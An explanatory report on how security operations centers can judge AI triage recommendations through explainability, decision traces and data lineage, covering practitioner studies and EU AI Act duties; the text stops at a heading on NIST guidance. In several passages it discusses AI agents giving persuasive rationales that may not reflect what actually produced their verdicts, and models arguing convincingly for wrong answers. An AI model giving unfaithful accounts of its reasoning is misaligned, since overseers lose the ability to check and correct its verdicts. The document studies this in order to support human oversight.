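# Explainability, traceability and data lineage as requirements for trusting AI recommendations in security operations

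## What a security team receives from an AI system, and three questions to ask of it

A security team can demand explainability, traceability and data lineage from an AI system before acting on its output. A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. An AI system in a SOC recommends a verdict (this alert is harmless) or an action (cut this laptop off from the network). The person who receives the recommendation has to decide how far to believe it before acting on it.

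### From log to response

Laptops, servers, applications and cloud services write logs, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes as information about what is happening within the source, such as a user's activity on a device. One machine's logs are of little use alone, so a SOC gathers them in a SIEM (security information and event management system), a central store that analysts can search. Small programs called collectors send the logs from the sources to the SIEM. If a collector stops, the SIEM keeps running but receives nothing more from that source. A search over the gap returns no results, just as it would if nothing had happened.

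Detection rules run over the stored logs and raise alerts, which are notices that some activity may be an attack. A rule might raise an alert whenever an account signs in from a country for the first time. Security software on laptops and servers also raises alerts. In the SANS Institute's yearly survey of SOC staff, 86% of respondents said these endpoint alerts prompt their team to start work, while 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*).

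Next comes triage, the first decision on an alert: close it as harmless or escalate it for investigation. In many SOCs junior analysts do the triage and more experienced ones investigate what they pass on. If the investigation confirms an attack, the team responds by resetting a password, blocking an address or isolating a machine. Software can carry out some of these responses itself by following playbooks, the predefined sequences of actions described in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *What is SIEM?*

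During triage, an analyst or program can mistake harmless activity for an attack (a false positive) or an attack for harmless activity (a false negative). A false positive takes time to investigate, perhaps half an hour to establish that an odd sign-in was an employee on holiday. It does more harm if the response has already begun, for example by isolating the payroll server on payday. A false negative leaves an attacker inside, unnoticed and with a working account, and the potential loss has no obvious limit. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites IBM's 2024 estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. A $50 investigation therefore pays for itself even if only one alert in about 100,000 would otherwise have led to a breach of that size.

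By that arithmetic, a SOC should investigate every alert, but it can't. Ten thousand alerts a day, at half an hour each, would occupy 625 analysts on eight-hour shifts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey which found that 55% of alerts go uninvestigated. Dropzone AI, the company behind the survey, sells software that investigates alerts, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

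Real attacks are also very rare among alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Other SOCs will differ, but at that rate, a model that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless alerts will very probably flag the one attack in 10,000 alerts, along with about 100 harmless ones. A flagged alert then has roughly a 1% chance of being real. Each false positive takes little effort to dismiss, but analysts who face enough of them start to suppress whole classes of alerts or skim by severity label. False positives therefore lead to false negatives, because attackers can hide among the alerts that analysts skip.

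### A score, or a verdict with reasons

SOCs hope that AI will relieve this shortage of attention, and two quite different kinds of system go by that name.

A classifier is a model trained on past alerts that analysts have marked as attacks or as harmless. It computes a score for each new alert, usually between 0 and 1, from a fixed list of measurements, such as the hour of the sign-in, the volume of data transferred and whether the country is new for this account. The SOC picks a threshold, and alerts that score below it drop down the queue or out of it. An ordinary classifier returns the same score for the same measurements as long as the version is the same. Its output doesn't include reasons for the score unless someone adds a method for extracting them.

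A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with access to the SOC's tools. The agent receives the alert as text. The model writes a search, software runs it against the SIEM or another system and returns the results, and the model writes the next search. After a number of rounds, it writes a verdict and a rationale, which gives its reasons in plain language. A 2025 research note by the advisory firm Gartner, republished by the security vendor Sangfor, lists triage, investigation and advice on containment among the uses of such agents, and warns that they are prone to "hallucinations or incorrect assumptions". Some agents can also carry out the containment themselves by sending commands to other systems.

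An agent may run different searches each time it investigates the same alert, so a security team cannot work out afterwards what it did from the alert alone. The same model also writes the rationale that comes with every verdict. Although the rationale reads like a colleague's case notes, nothing in the way a language model generates text guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict.

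Most SOCs now use AI in some form. In Crowley's SANS survey of 444 people, published in June 2026, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. SANS is a training organization and doesn't sell SOC software, though vendors sponsor the survey.

That 79% covers everything from an old malware classifier to a chatbot in a browser tab, and agents are much less common. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams actively used agents for any purpose and another 20% were running a closed pilot. Gartner's estimate is far lower, at 1% to 5% of the market, according to Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026), but it covers only stand-alone agents that work across a SOC's tools. Gartner counts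 the AI assistants inside existing security products separately, at 20% to 50%, and notes that vendors market many of them as agents. This difference in what counts as an agent probably explains much of the gap.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a finance employee's account signs in from a new country at 02:14 and downloads 4.2 GB of data. A classifier scores the resulting alert 0.90. An agent investigates the alert and recommends closing it because the employee is traveling.

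The night-shift analyst now has two conflicting outputs, and the one written in full sentences, the agent's verdict, is wrong because an attacker had stolen the account. The agent relied on a travel record that was three weeks old. It also searched the remote-access logs, which record connections to the company's network from outside, but found nothing because the log collector had stopped at 01:50, 24 minutes before the sign-in.

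An explanation of the agent's verdict would show that it was based on the travel record. A trace would show that the agent searched the remote-access logs, got no results and then recommended closing the alert. Lineage would show that the travel record was three weeks old and that no remote-access logs had reached the SIEM since 01:50.

### Why, by what steps, from what data

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn, accurately and usefully, why a system gave an output. For a classifier, this usually means learning which measurements raised or lowered the score, which in the invented case might be the new country and the size of the download. For an agent, it means learning which evidence decided the verdict. The definition includes "usefully" because a complete printout of a model's internal numbers is accurate, but an analyst could not use it at 02:14.

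Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records, the steps, versions and inputs that produced a particular output. The record for one recommendation is a decision trace, which holds the inputs, the model version, the queries and their results, the intermediate decisions and the outcome. The software around the model can write most of the trace as the work happens, so the trace needn't depend on the model's own explanation of what it did.

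Data lineage is the record of where data came from, how it changed and where it was used. It follows the data instead of the recommendation, and one log source may feed thousands of recommendations. An investigator can trace lineage back from the agent's verdict to the stale travel record and the silent collector, then forward from the collector to every other recommendation since 01:50 that relied on a search of the same logs. Some of those may be wrong for the same reason, and studying the 02:14 alert alone would not reveal them.

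A SOC can have explainability, traceability or data lineage without the other two. A dashboard may explain a classifier's score by showing which measurements raised it, but if nobody stores the model version or the inputs, nobody can reproduce the score six months and two retrainings later. An agent's software may log all forty of its searches with their results, so an auditor can trace the investigation step by step and still not know which results determined the verdict. A SIEM team may document the lineage of its logs, including the origin and every conversion of each field, then feed them to a vendor's model that keeps no record of its work and gives no reasons.

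Explainability, traceability and data lineage are separate from accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. A program that closes every alert is perfectly explainable, and its trace fits on one line. At the base rate of 0.01%, it would also be right 99.99% of the time while missing every attack, so accuracy alone is a poor measure when attacks are this rare. A classifier that nobody can interpret may still have an excellent record on past alerts. Explanations, traces and lineage help people find out whether they should believe a particular recommendation, and why it failed if it did, but they don't make it correct.

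### Faithfulness, calibration and appropriate reliance

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output, regardless of how plausible it sounds. Suppose the travel record did decide the agent's verdict in the invented case. The rationale was then faithful even though the verdict was wrong, and an analyst who checked the record's date would have caught the error. Now suppose the agent would have closed the alert anyway, because it closes nearly every alert that involves the finance department. An analyst could then find the travel record up to date and be reassured by a fact that had no effect on the verdict. The rationale would read the same in both cases, but one way to tell them apart is to remove the travel record, run the agent again several times and see whether the verdict changes.

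Calibration concerns the confidence that a system attaches to its verdicts. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with actual frequency: of verdicts given 80% confidence, 80% are right. For a classifier's score this means

P(attack | score = *p*) = *p*

for every value of *p*, so that among many alerts scoring 0.90, nine in ten are attacks. A number between 0 and 1 does not become a probability just by looking like one. Developers often train classifiers on a mixture with far more attacks than a SOC ever sees, since a model learns little from one attack in 10,000 alerts. Say the mixture was half attacks and half harmless, and the classifier was calibrated on it. A score of 0.90 then means that the evidence favors an attack by nine to one. In a SOC where only one alert in 10,000 is an attack, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.09%. The night-shift analyst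 who reads 0.90 as "almost certainly an attack" may be out by a factor of a thousand, unless someone has corrected the score for local conditions.

Good calibration isn't enough either. In that SOC, a classifier that gave every alert a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish one alert from another.

Appropriate reliance means that analysts follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Greater trust does not produce this, because an analyst who trusts an agent more will accept more of its mistakes along with more of its correct verdicts. A fluent rationale can have the same effect. A team also cannot measure appropriate reliance by counting correct decisions. Suppose an agent recommends closing 100 alerts, 90 of them harmless and 10 of them attacks. One analyst accepts every recommendation and is right 90 times. A second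 overrules 20, covering the 10 attacks and 10 harmless alerts, and is also right 90 times. The first analyst's errors let 10 attacks continue, while the second's led to about five hours of work on harmless alerts.

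## What analysts, engineers and managers need to know before they act

In the invented case, the night-shift analyst has minutes to decide whether to close the 02:14 alert. The next morning, the log-collection engineer needs to know which other recommendations relied on the silent collector. A manager may later have to tell the company's directors why nobody stopped the download. One explanation won't serve all of them, so a team should find out who will use an explanation, and for which decision, before it buys or builds a tool to produce it. Researchers have mostly studied these needs by asking people who work in SOCs, and in one case by reading what analysts typed into a chatbot.

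### Correct output first, then context

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about machine-learning tools in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). The interviewees complained first about wrong output, especially false positives, although researchers at the time commonly assumed that SOCs avoided such tools because nobody could interpret them. One manager said that customers immediately throw out a tool whose false positives annoy them. Interviewees forgave missed attacks more easily, because they expected every tool to miss some and hoped that another tool would catch them. It is still unclear which factor mattered most, because ten of the 18 named correct classification as a factor in choosing a tool, and ten named usability, which includes understanding the output.

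An analyst can usually find the detection rule that raised an alert, but that helps little if the rule is complicated and someone else wrote it. The same manager described staff searching for a rule's author to ask what the rule meant. A SOC that prefers rules to models for their explainability should record who wrote each rule and what it was for.

Mink and colleagues also described four kinds of explanation to the 18 interviewees: highlighted features (the measurements that counted most toward the classification), a confidence figure, similar past cases, and the relevant history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 interviewees thought each kind would help. They wanted to check whether the model was right and to understand what was happening on the network. Several would use a confidence figure to check the model, but nobody mentioned using one to understand network activity.

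Even with features highlighted, people didn't know what to do next. One manager compared machine-learning output to a car's check-engine light, which shows the driver little more than that something is wrong. That manager wanted to know which addresses and ports to block to keep an intruder from reaching other machines. Another manager was wary of such advice because it might conflict with playbooks the organization had already approved. Only two of the 18 interviewees were security analysts, while seven were managers, so these views mostly don't come from people who do triage.

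*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey of 248 SOC staff with 24 interviews, nine of them with triage analysts. During triage, interviewees wanted a short summary, known signs of attack such as a blacklisted domain, and the next action. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores. Staff who investigate escalated alerts wanted to see how several alerts fitted together, ideally on a timeline. The most senior group, which includes threat hunters (analysts who search for attackers that no alert has caught), wanted more detail about the model itself, but this group had only four interviewees.

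Analysts in both studies wanted local context. One person told Rastogi and colleagues that a confidence percentage would mean more with some context about how the system arrived at it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 practitioners in 17 organizations, a SOC manager described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. An explanation that listed the size, the encryption and the hour would have been faithful, but it wouldn't have helped an analyst who didn't know the backup schedule.

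### Evidence or a verdict

People may ask for different things at work than they do in interviews. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems. In 31% of the queries, they wanted help with commands, typically to learn what a line from a log would do. Another 22% were about writing and editing, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

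Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. They recommend that investigation tools show log excerpts and related evidence by default and leave out the label "malicious" or "harmless".

The 4% is weaker support for this than it looks. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from entering confidential data, so they had little reason to ask it for a verdict on a customer's alert. They could also get an opinion without asking for one, because the model's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behavior, and many recommended follow-up actions. The researchers categorized the questions but not the answers, and they had no data on whether the answers were right or whether triage improved.

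The sample was also uneven. All 45 analysts were volunteers, one of them wrote about 600 of the queries, and 34 used the model only lightly. Ndichu and colleagues class the study as early, unreplicated evidence from a single organization. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites it among the evidence that practitioners see AI as an aid rather than an autonomous decision-maker. If several papers report that conclusion, they may be relying on the same 45 analysts. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that supported the work, plans a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts of their experience.

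In the eSentire data, one analyst repeatedly asked the chatbot which model version it was, then stopped using it. Singh and colleagues cautiously suggest that the analyst had an unmet need for transparency. The analyst could have found the version in a decision trace.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners in 2025 and 2026, several of whom already used language models in their work. Many named lack of explainability as a major challenge and wanted incident assessments to include the reasoning and sources so that they could check the result. Others doubted that seeing the reasoning and sources would protect them. One analyst warned that a model's citations are not always reliable, and an engineer had seen models produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

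An analyst can check a citation by opening the log entry to see whether it exists and supports the claim. Persuasive reasoning is harder to check because it may leave out important evidence. In the invented case, the agent could have cited the travel record correctly without mentioning that the remote-access logs had stopped. The analyst needs a citation and date for each source, and a warning about any source that was not sending data.

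Omission is also a known problem in longer texts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong. A manager who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

### Why people stop checking

Thurner and colleagues asked participants to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC: invented facts, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and over-reliance, which means depending on the output too much to oversee it properly. Participants rated over-reliance highest in almost all the interviews. They feared that an analyst would trust a wrong answer and let an attack through. One chief information security officer said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". Because the researchers supplied the list, the result doesn't show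 that participants would have put over-reliance first unprompted.

That is a change from the interviews by Mink and colleagues, where false positives were the reason to discard a tool. Most of the later participants wanted language models to lean toward false positives and leave the final check to people. But false positives already far outnumber real attacks, and adding more could lead overloaded analysts to skim alerts and miss the attacks that the change was meant to help them catch.

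Participants named seven human factors that lead to over-reliance:

- **Lack of expertise:** analysts who know less about the subject trust automated suggestions more than senior colleagues do.
- **Familiarization:** people who use the model constantly become less able to check its work independently.
- **Normalization:** as trust grows, people drift into accepting output without criticism.
- **Time pressure:** a heavy workload makes acceptance a tempting shortcut.
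- **Burnout and fatigue:** exhausted people have less attention left for evaluating an answer.
- **Presentation bias:** a model can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer.
- **Identification:** people feel less accountable for a decision that they share with an AI system.

A written rationale might help with the first of these, since it can point a junior analyst to the relevant evidence. It won't relieve fatigue or reduce the workload, and it may make presentation bias worse. Normalization is hard to notice while it is happening. One SOC manager described how people skip a review because the model has been fine so far, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to delegate to it. A log of which recommendations analysts checked before accepting would at least make this drift visible.

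Rastogi and colleagues report that their participants were willing to accept output from less accurate systems if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They treat this largely as a point in favor of good explanations, but it also means that a SOC comparing two products might choose the less accurate one because its explanations are better. One of their interviewees thought that extra information would save time even if it were right only 60% of the time, because analysts would learn from experience when to believe it. Analysts in a SOC learn this slowly, though, because when they close a real attack as harmless, nobody corrects the mistake until the attack is discovered some other way, if it ever is.

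Their paper also includes a "trust–explainability curve", on which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls once the detail becomes overwhelming. The researchers drew it by sorting interview statements by level of detail, giving each a trust score and averaging the scores. They call the curve conceptual, and it shouldn't be used to decide how long a rationale should be. Its peak is where analysts trust the system most, which may not be where they make the best decisions.

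### Which tasks people trust AI with

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a separate survey from the SANS study of SOCs cited earlier, reports where 536 practitioners were confident in AI decisions without human involvement. The most trusted task was classifying threats (49%), followed by deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first (40%), then alert triage and incident response (37% each). Only 30% trusted AI to confirm that a threat was real, and 29% to judge unusual behavior.

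Bromiley interprets the answers to mean that AI does well on structured classification and badly on new situations that depend on context. That is plausible, but the answers are somewhat inconsistent, since more people trusted AI to respond to an incident than to confirm that there was one. Respondents probably read the short labels differently, because "incident response" could mean drafting a report or disconnecting a server. A team can get more useful answers from its own staff by asking about specific actions, such as whether the system may close a repeated sign-in alert or isolate a laptop.

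Security practitioners seem to use AI more cautiously than the discussion around it suggests. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025. Posters talked most about incident response and triage, but those describing tools they had adopted more often mentioned low-risk tasks with easily checked results. They rarely let a system act on its own from start to finish. The researchers couldn't verify posters' jobs, and Reddit users may be keener on new technology than most of the profession.

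One exception is a company with more than 150,000 employees, whose security chief told Thurner and colleagues that it had already automated triage of "impossible traveler" alerts. These fire when one account signs in from two distant places within too short a time, and are similar to the alert in the invented case. Managers in these interviews tended to stress the value of automation, while analysts stressed the need for manual checks, although the researchers didn't design the study to compare roles.

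About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that AI guidance had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times. Those figures include only the mistakes that teams discovered, and some teams that reported none may not have checked. Only 25% tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, so many teams have little idea how many attacks their system misses.

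In the same survey, half of a separate group of security leaders reported a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception. But the leader group had only 57 people, so their figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and the two groups may not come from the same organizations. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, so the survey isn't free of commercial interests.

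In an interview for Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley advised analysts to learn how a tool fails and to verify "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". Analysts, engineers and managers face different consequences when a tool is wrong, which is another reason to ask them separately.

### Stated wants are not measured benefits

People can say what they look at, what confuses them and what they had to find out for themselves. They are much less reliable at judging whether an explanation would improve their decisions. Someone may ask for a rationale and feel more certain after reading it, yet be wrong more often. Interviews and surveys can't detect this, because nobody compares the decisions with the correct answers.

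The conditions also differ from real work. Mink and colleagues discussed sample explanations in an hour-long call, with no queue of alerts waiting. Thurner and colleagues recruited volunteers with experience using language models and asked them to sketch an ideal workflow built around one. These participants often recommended practices they had not put in place. Almost all mentioned having the model look up relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported doing it.

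Rastogi and colleagues describe a small test in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or explanations adapted to their role. With the adapted explanations, average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. They don't say how many analysts took part, and neither result measures whether the verdicts were correct. Analysts who triage faster may be dismissing real attacks more quickly, and if the model is overconfident, analysts whose trust matches its confidence will trust it too much. Only experiments that score analysts' decisions against known answers can show whether an explanation helps.

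Interviews are the right way to start, because they show which questions come up and who asks them. A team can do this with little effort by asking each person involved in ten recent recommendations what they had to look up before they could act.

### Needs by role

The table below draws on what practitioners told Mink, Rastogi, Thurner and their colleagues, and applies it to the invented case where that helps. The times are rough estimates because none of these researchers timed each role. They didn't interview auditors either, so the last row extends what senior analysts told Rastogi and colleagues. Those analysts wanted explanations that end up in compliance or legal reports to be traceable to a particular model, configuration, time and set of training data. Legal duties may add further requirements.

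| Role | Question | Time available | Record or explanation that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage analyst | Can I close this alert, or should I escalate it? | Minutes | A reason of one or two sentences, with the deciding evidence, its date and a link to the original entry, plus a warning about missing data. In the invented case: the travel record is three weeks old, and no remote-access logs have arrived since 01:50. |
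| Incident responder | What has the attacker reached, and what should I isolate first? | Minutes for the first containment, then hours or days | A timeline that connects related alerts, the agent's searches with their results, and a note of what each affected machine does for the business. |
| Detection engineer | Why was the system wrong, and which other alerts have the same fault? | Days | The stored inputs and model version, the features that counted most across many alerts, the author and purpose of each rule, and the lineage from a failed source to every recommendation that used it. |
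| Manager | Which recommendations may staff accept without checking, and who answers for a mistake? | Days or weeks | Attacks caught and missed for each type of alert, how often analysts checked and overruled the system, and the name of the person who approved each automated action. |
| Auditor | What happened, who decided, and can the organization prove it? | Weeks, often starting months after the event | The complete decision trace, protected against later changes, with the model version, configuration, data sources, times and human approvals. |

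## What laws and official guidance require

An auditor who asks a SOC for a complete decision trace may be relying on a law, a contract or only good practice. The difference matters when a vendor refuses to supply the trace. The most detailed law is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU and organizations that use them there. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from Western security agencies is voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract.

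Most of the Act's duties on data, records and explanations apply only to "high-risk" systems. Most SOC tools probably aren't high-risk, but a tool that monitors employees may be.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A SOC that buys a tool is a deployer, and one that builds its own is usually both. A large company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

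Article 10 comes closest to requiring data lineage. Providers must manage the data they use to train, validate and test a model, including its origin, how it was labeled and cleaned, and any gaps. This applies only to development. In the invented case, the three-week-old travel record and the missing remote-access logs were input data, which Article 26 covers. Deployers must ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The travel record arguably fails that test, but Article 26 doesn't require anyone to record how old the data is.

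For traceability, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, according to the full wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Providers of other systems have to judge which events are relevant, and the article doesn't mention an agent's queries or their results. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so if an intrusion is discovered later than that, the record of the recommendation that let the attacker in may be gone.

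Article 13, one of two articles that deal with explanations, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", describe any features that help to explain its output. A vendor whose product has no such features doesn't clearly break this rule.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a deployer's decision, not to the analyst. The decision must have relied on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses (critical infrastructure excepted) and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employee suspended because of a monitoring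 score might qualify.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, overrule and stop. It also mentions automation bias, the over-reliance that worried practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time for review, so a night-shift analyst with 300 alerts waiting may not have time to use their authority to overrule an agent.

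### Why a duty to log is easier to verify

An inspector can check compliance with a logging requirement without knowing much about machine learning, for example by picking twenty recommendations at random and asking for their records. Some records may be missing or list a model version that the SOC wasn't running that day. If the SIEM still holds the original data, the inspector can also repeat a logged search and compare the results.

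Explanations are harder to test. Clarity depends on the reader, and a clear explanation can still misrepresent how the agent reached its verdict. The inspector could confirm that a cited travel record exists and is up to date without learning whether it affected the verdict. To find that out, the inspector would have to rerun the agent without the record, and the vendor may not give inspectors access to the system.

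Article 86 avoids part of this difficulty because an employer can describe the system's role and the reasons for the employer's decision without explaining how the model works internally. That explanation may be accurate about the decision but leave the score unexplained.

A log kept to meet a logging duty can look complete because it holds thousands of start and stop times, but those times alone are not enough to reconstruct a verdict. A SOC should therefore specify in the contract which fields the vendor must log.

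### The exclusion for cybersecurity tools

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. SOC tools rarely belong to this group. A system can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use. Annex III includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply, so a power company's SOC might expect its tools to qualify.

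Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals guide interpretation and aren't binding on their own, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the same position on these components. One example on the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that watches network traffic on an electricity grid and alerts security staff to possible intrusions, is very close to a SOC tool. The Commission places it outside the high-risk class.

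Unlike that system, an agent that can isolate a substation controller doesn't work independently of the equipment that controls the physical grid. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, includes in its definition of a safety component any component whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. If isolating a controller by mistake could cut the power to a hospital, the company can't safely assume that the exclusion applies. The Commission's examples don't include a security tool with that much control. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the system would be high-risk under the draft guidelines only if a member state had formally identified the company as a critical entity.

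### When a tool monitors employees

Insider-threat monitors look for signs that an employee may steal data or sabotage systems. They typically compare each person's file access, sign-in hours and downloads with their own past behavior or their colleagues', and produce a risk score.

Annex III of the EU AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people in work relationships. The European Commission's draft interprets this broadly, so that monitoring alone is enough and behavior includes potential adherence to workplace rules. The draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example. This description fits insider-threat monitoring systems fairly well.

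The same draft excludes systems whose sole purpose is medical, safety-related or to protect the employer's property, and an insider-threat monitor also fits that exclusion. None of the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page involves insider threats, so they don't settle whether such a monitor is excluded.

Whether the exclusion applies probably depends on who receives the scores and what they do with them. If only the security team sees them and uses them to investigate possible data theft, the exclusion plausibly applies. If the personnel department gets a monthly list of the riskiest employees, or a manager checks the score before a promotion, the employer can no longer claim that the system exclusively protects assets.

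Under the draft, adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. It uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A risk score for each employee almost certainly counts as profiling. A vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting the product either, because the Commission would assess connected components, including agents, as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

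A company can also turn an ordinary security tool into a high-risk system by changing its purpose. Article 25 then treats the company as the provider, with the provider's duties on data, logs and design. The European Union now requires the original vendor to supply documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Many security vendors will presumably add this restriction to their terms. A personnel manager who asks the SOC for one employee's scores could therefore start a change that makes the company responsible for training data it has never seen.

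All of this is based on draft guidelines that the Commission published for consultation in May 2026 and may still change. The final version won't bind the courts.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Articles 10, 12, 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

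If a provider puts a model of a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A recital in the original Act equates this with a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It is unclear how that test applies to a monitor that the vendor retrains every month and that nobody has assessed under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

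The postponement doesn't include Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only listed high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. An employee who invoked the right before then would probably face a dispute over whether any system legally counts as high-risk yet.

Some duties already apply however a system is classified. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the amended article doesn't require any particular level. For a SOC, that could mean teaching analysts how its agent fails. The Act's general transparency rules have also applied since August 2026 (law firm Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They mostly require telling people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, which an analyst using an AI triage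 tool already knows.

### An alert classifier and an insider-threat monitor

The table below shows how these rules apply to two tools used by a company that operates in the EU. In this example, the company bought both tools from vendors, and neither tool can control physical equipment.

| Question | Alert classifier | Insider-threat monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system under the Act? | Yes, because it infers its output from data. A detection rule that a person wrote by hand is not. | Yes, if it uses a trained model. |
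| What is its purpose? | To rank alerts so that analysts see likely attacks first. | To score employees for signs of data theft or sabotage. |
| Does Annex III list that use? | Almost certainly not. It may process employees' sign-ins, but only to detect attacks. | Perhaps not, if only the security team uses the scores and only to protect company assets. Yes, if the scores influence appraisals, discipline or dismissal. |
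| Could the exemption for minor tasks help? | The company doesn't need it. | No, because the tool profiles people. |
| What applies now? | AI literacy measures and the GDPR. | The same, probably with a formal data-protection impact assessment and national employment law. |
| What changes in December 2027? | Nothing under Articles 10, 12, 13, 14 or 26. | If the tool is high-risk and not exempt as an older system, the vendor must meet Articles 10, 12, 13 and 14, and the company must meet Article 26. |
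| Who can demand an explanation under Article 86? | Nobody. | If the tool is high-risk, an employee whom a decision based on its score significantly harms. |

Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A company couldn't lawfully introduce such a monitoring system in secret, even though secrecy might help it catch an employee who steals carefully.

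A system's legal classification can also change when its use changes. Suppose a manager counts the high-scoring alerts on each employee's account and brings the total to the yearly appraisal. The model and its output haven't changed, but the company is now using them to evaluate behavior at work.

Separately from the AI Act, the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. Automatically suspending someone from work could qualify, but briefly locking their account probably has too small an effect.

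### Incident reports that need a decision trace

Two other EU laws create a need for decision traces, although neither requires them for AI. NIS2, a 2022 directive that member states implement in national law, covers many medium and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must submit a final report within a month of that notification, including the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident.

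In the hypothetical case, the root cause was the stolen account, but a useful report would also explain why the download continued after an alert had fired. To explain this, the company would need records of the agent's searches, their empty results and when the analyst accepted the recommendation. The times also matter for reporting deadlines, because a regulator may ask when the company became aware of the attack.

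DORA, a regulation that has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, requires a company to review how it responded after a major incident disrupts its core activities. The review must cover how promptly the company responded to security alerts and how effectively it escalated the incident. If an AI agent handled the first alert, the company can't do this properly without a record of what the agent did.

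### Voluntary guidance from NIST

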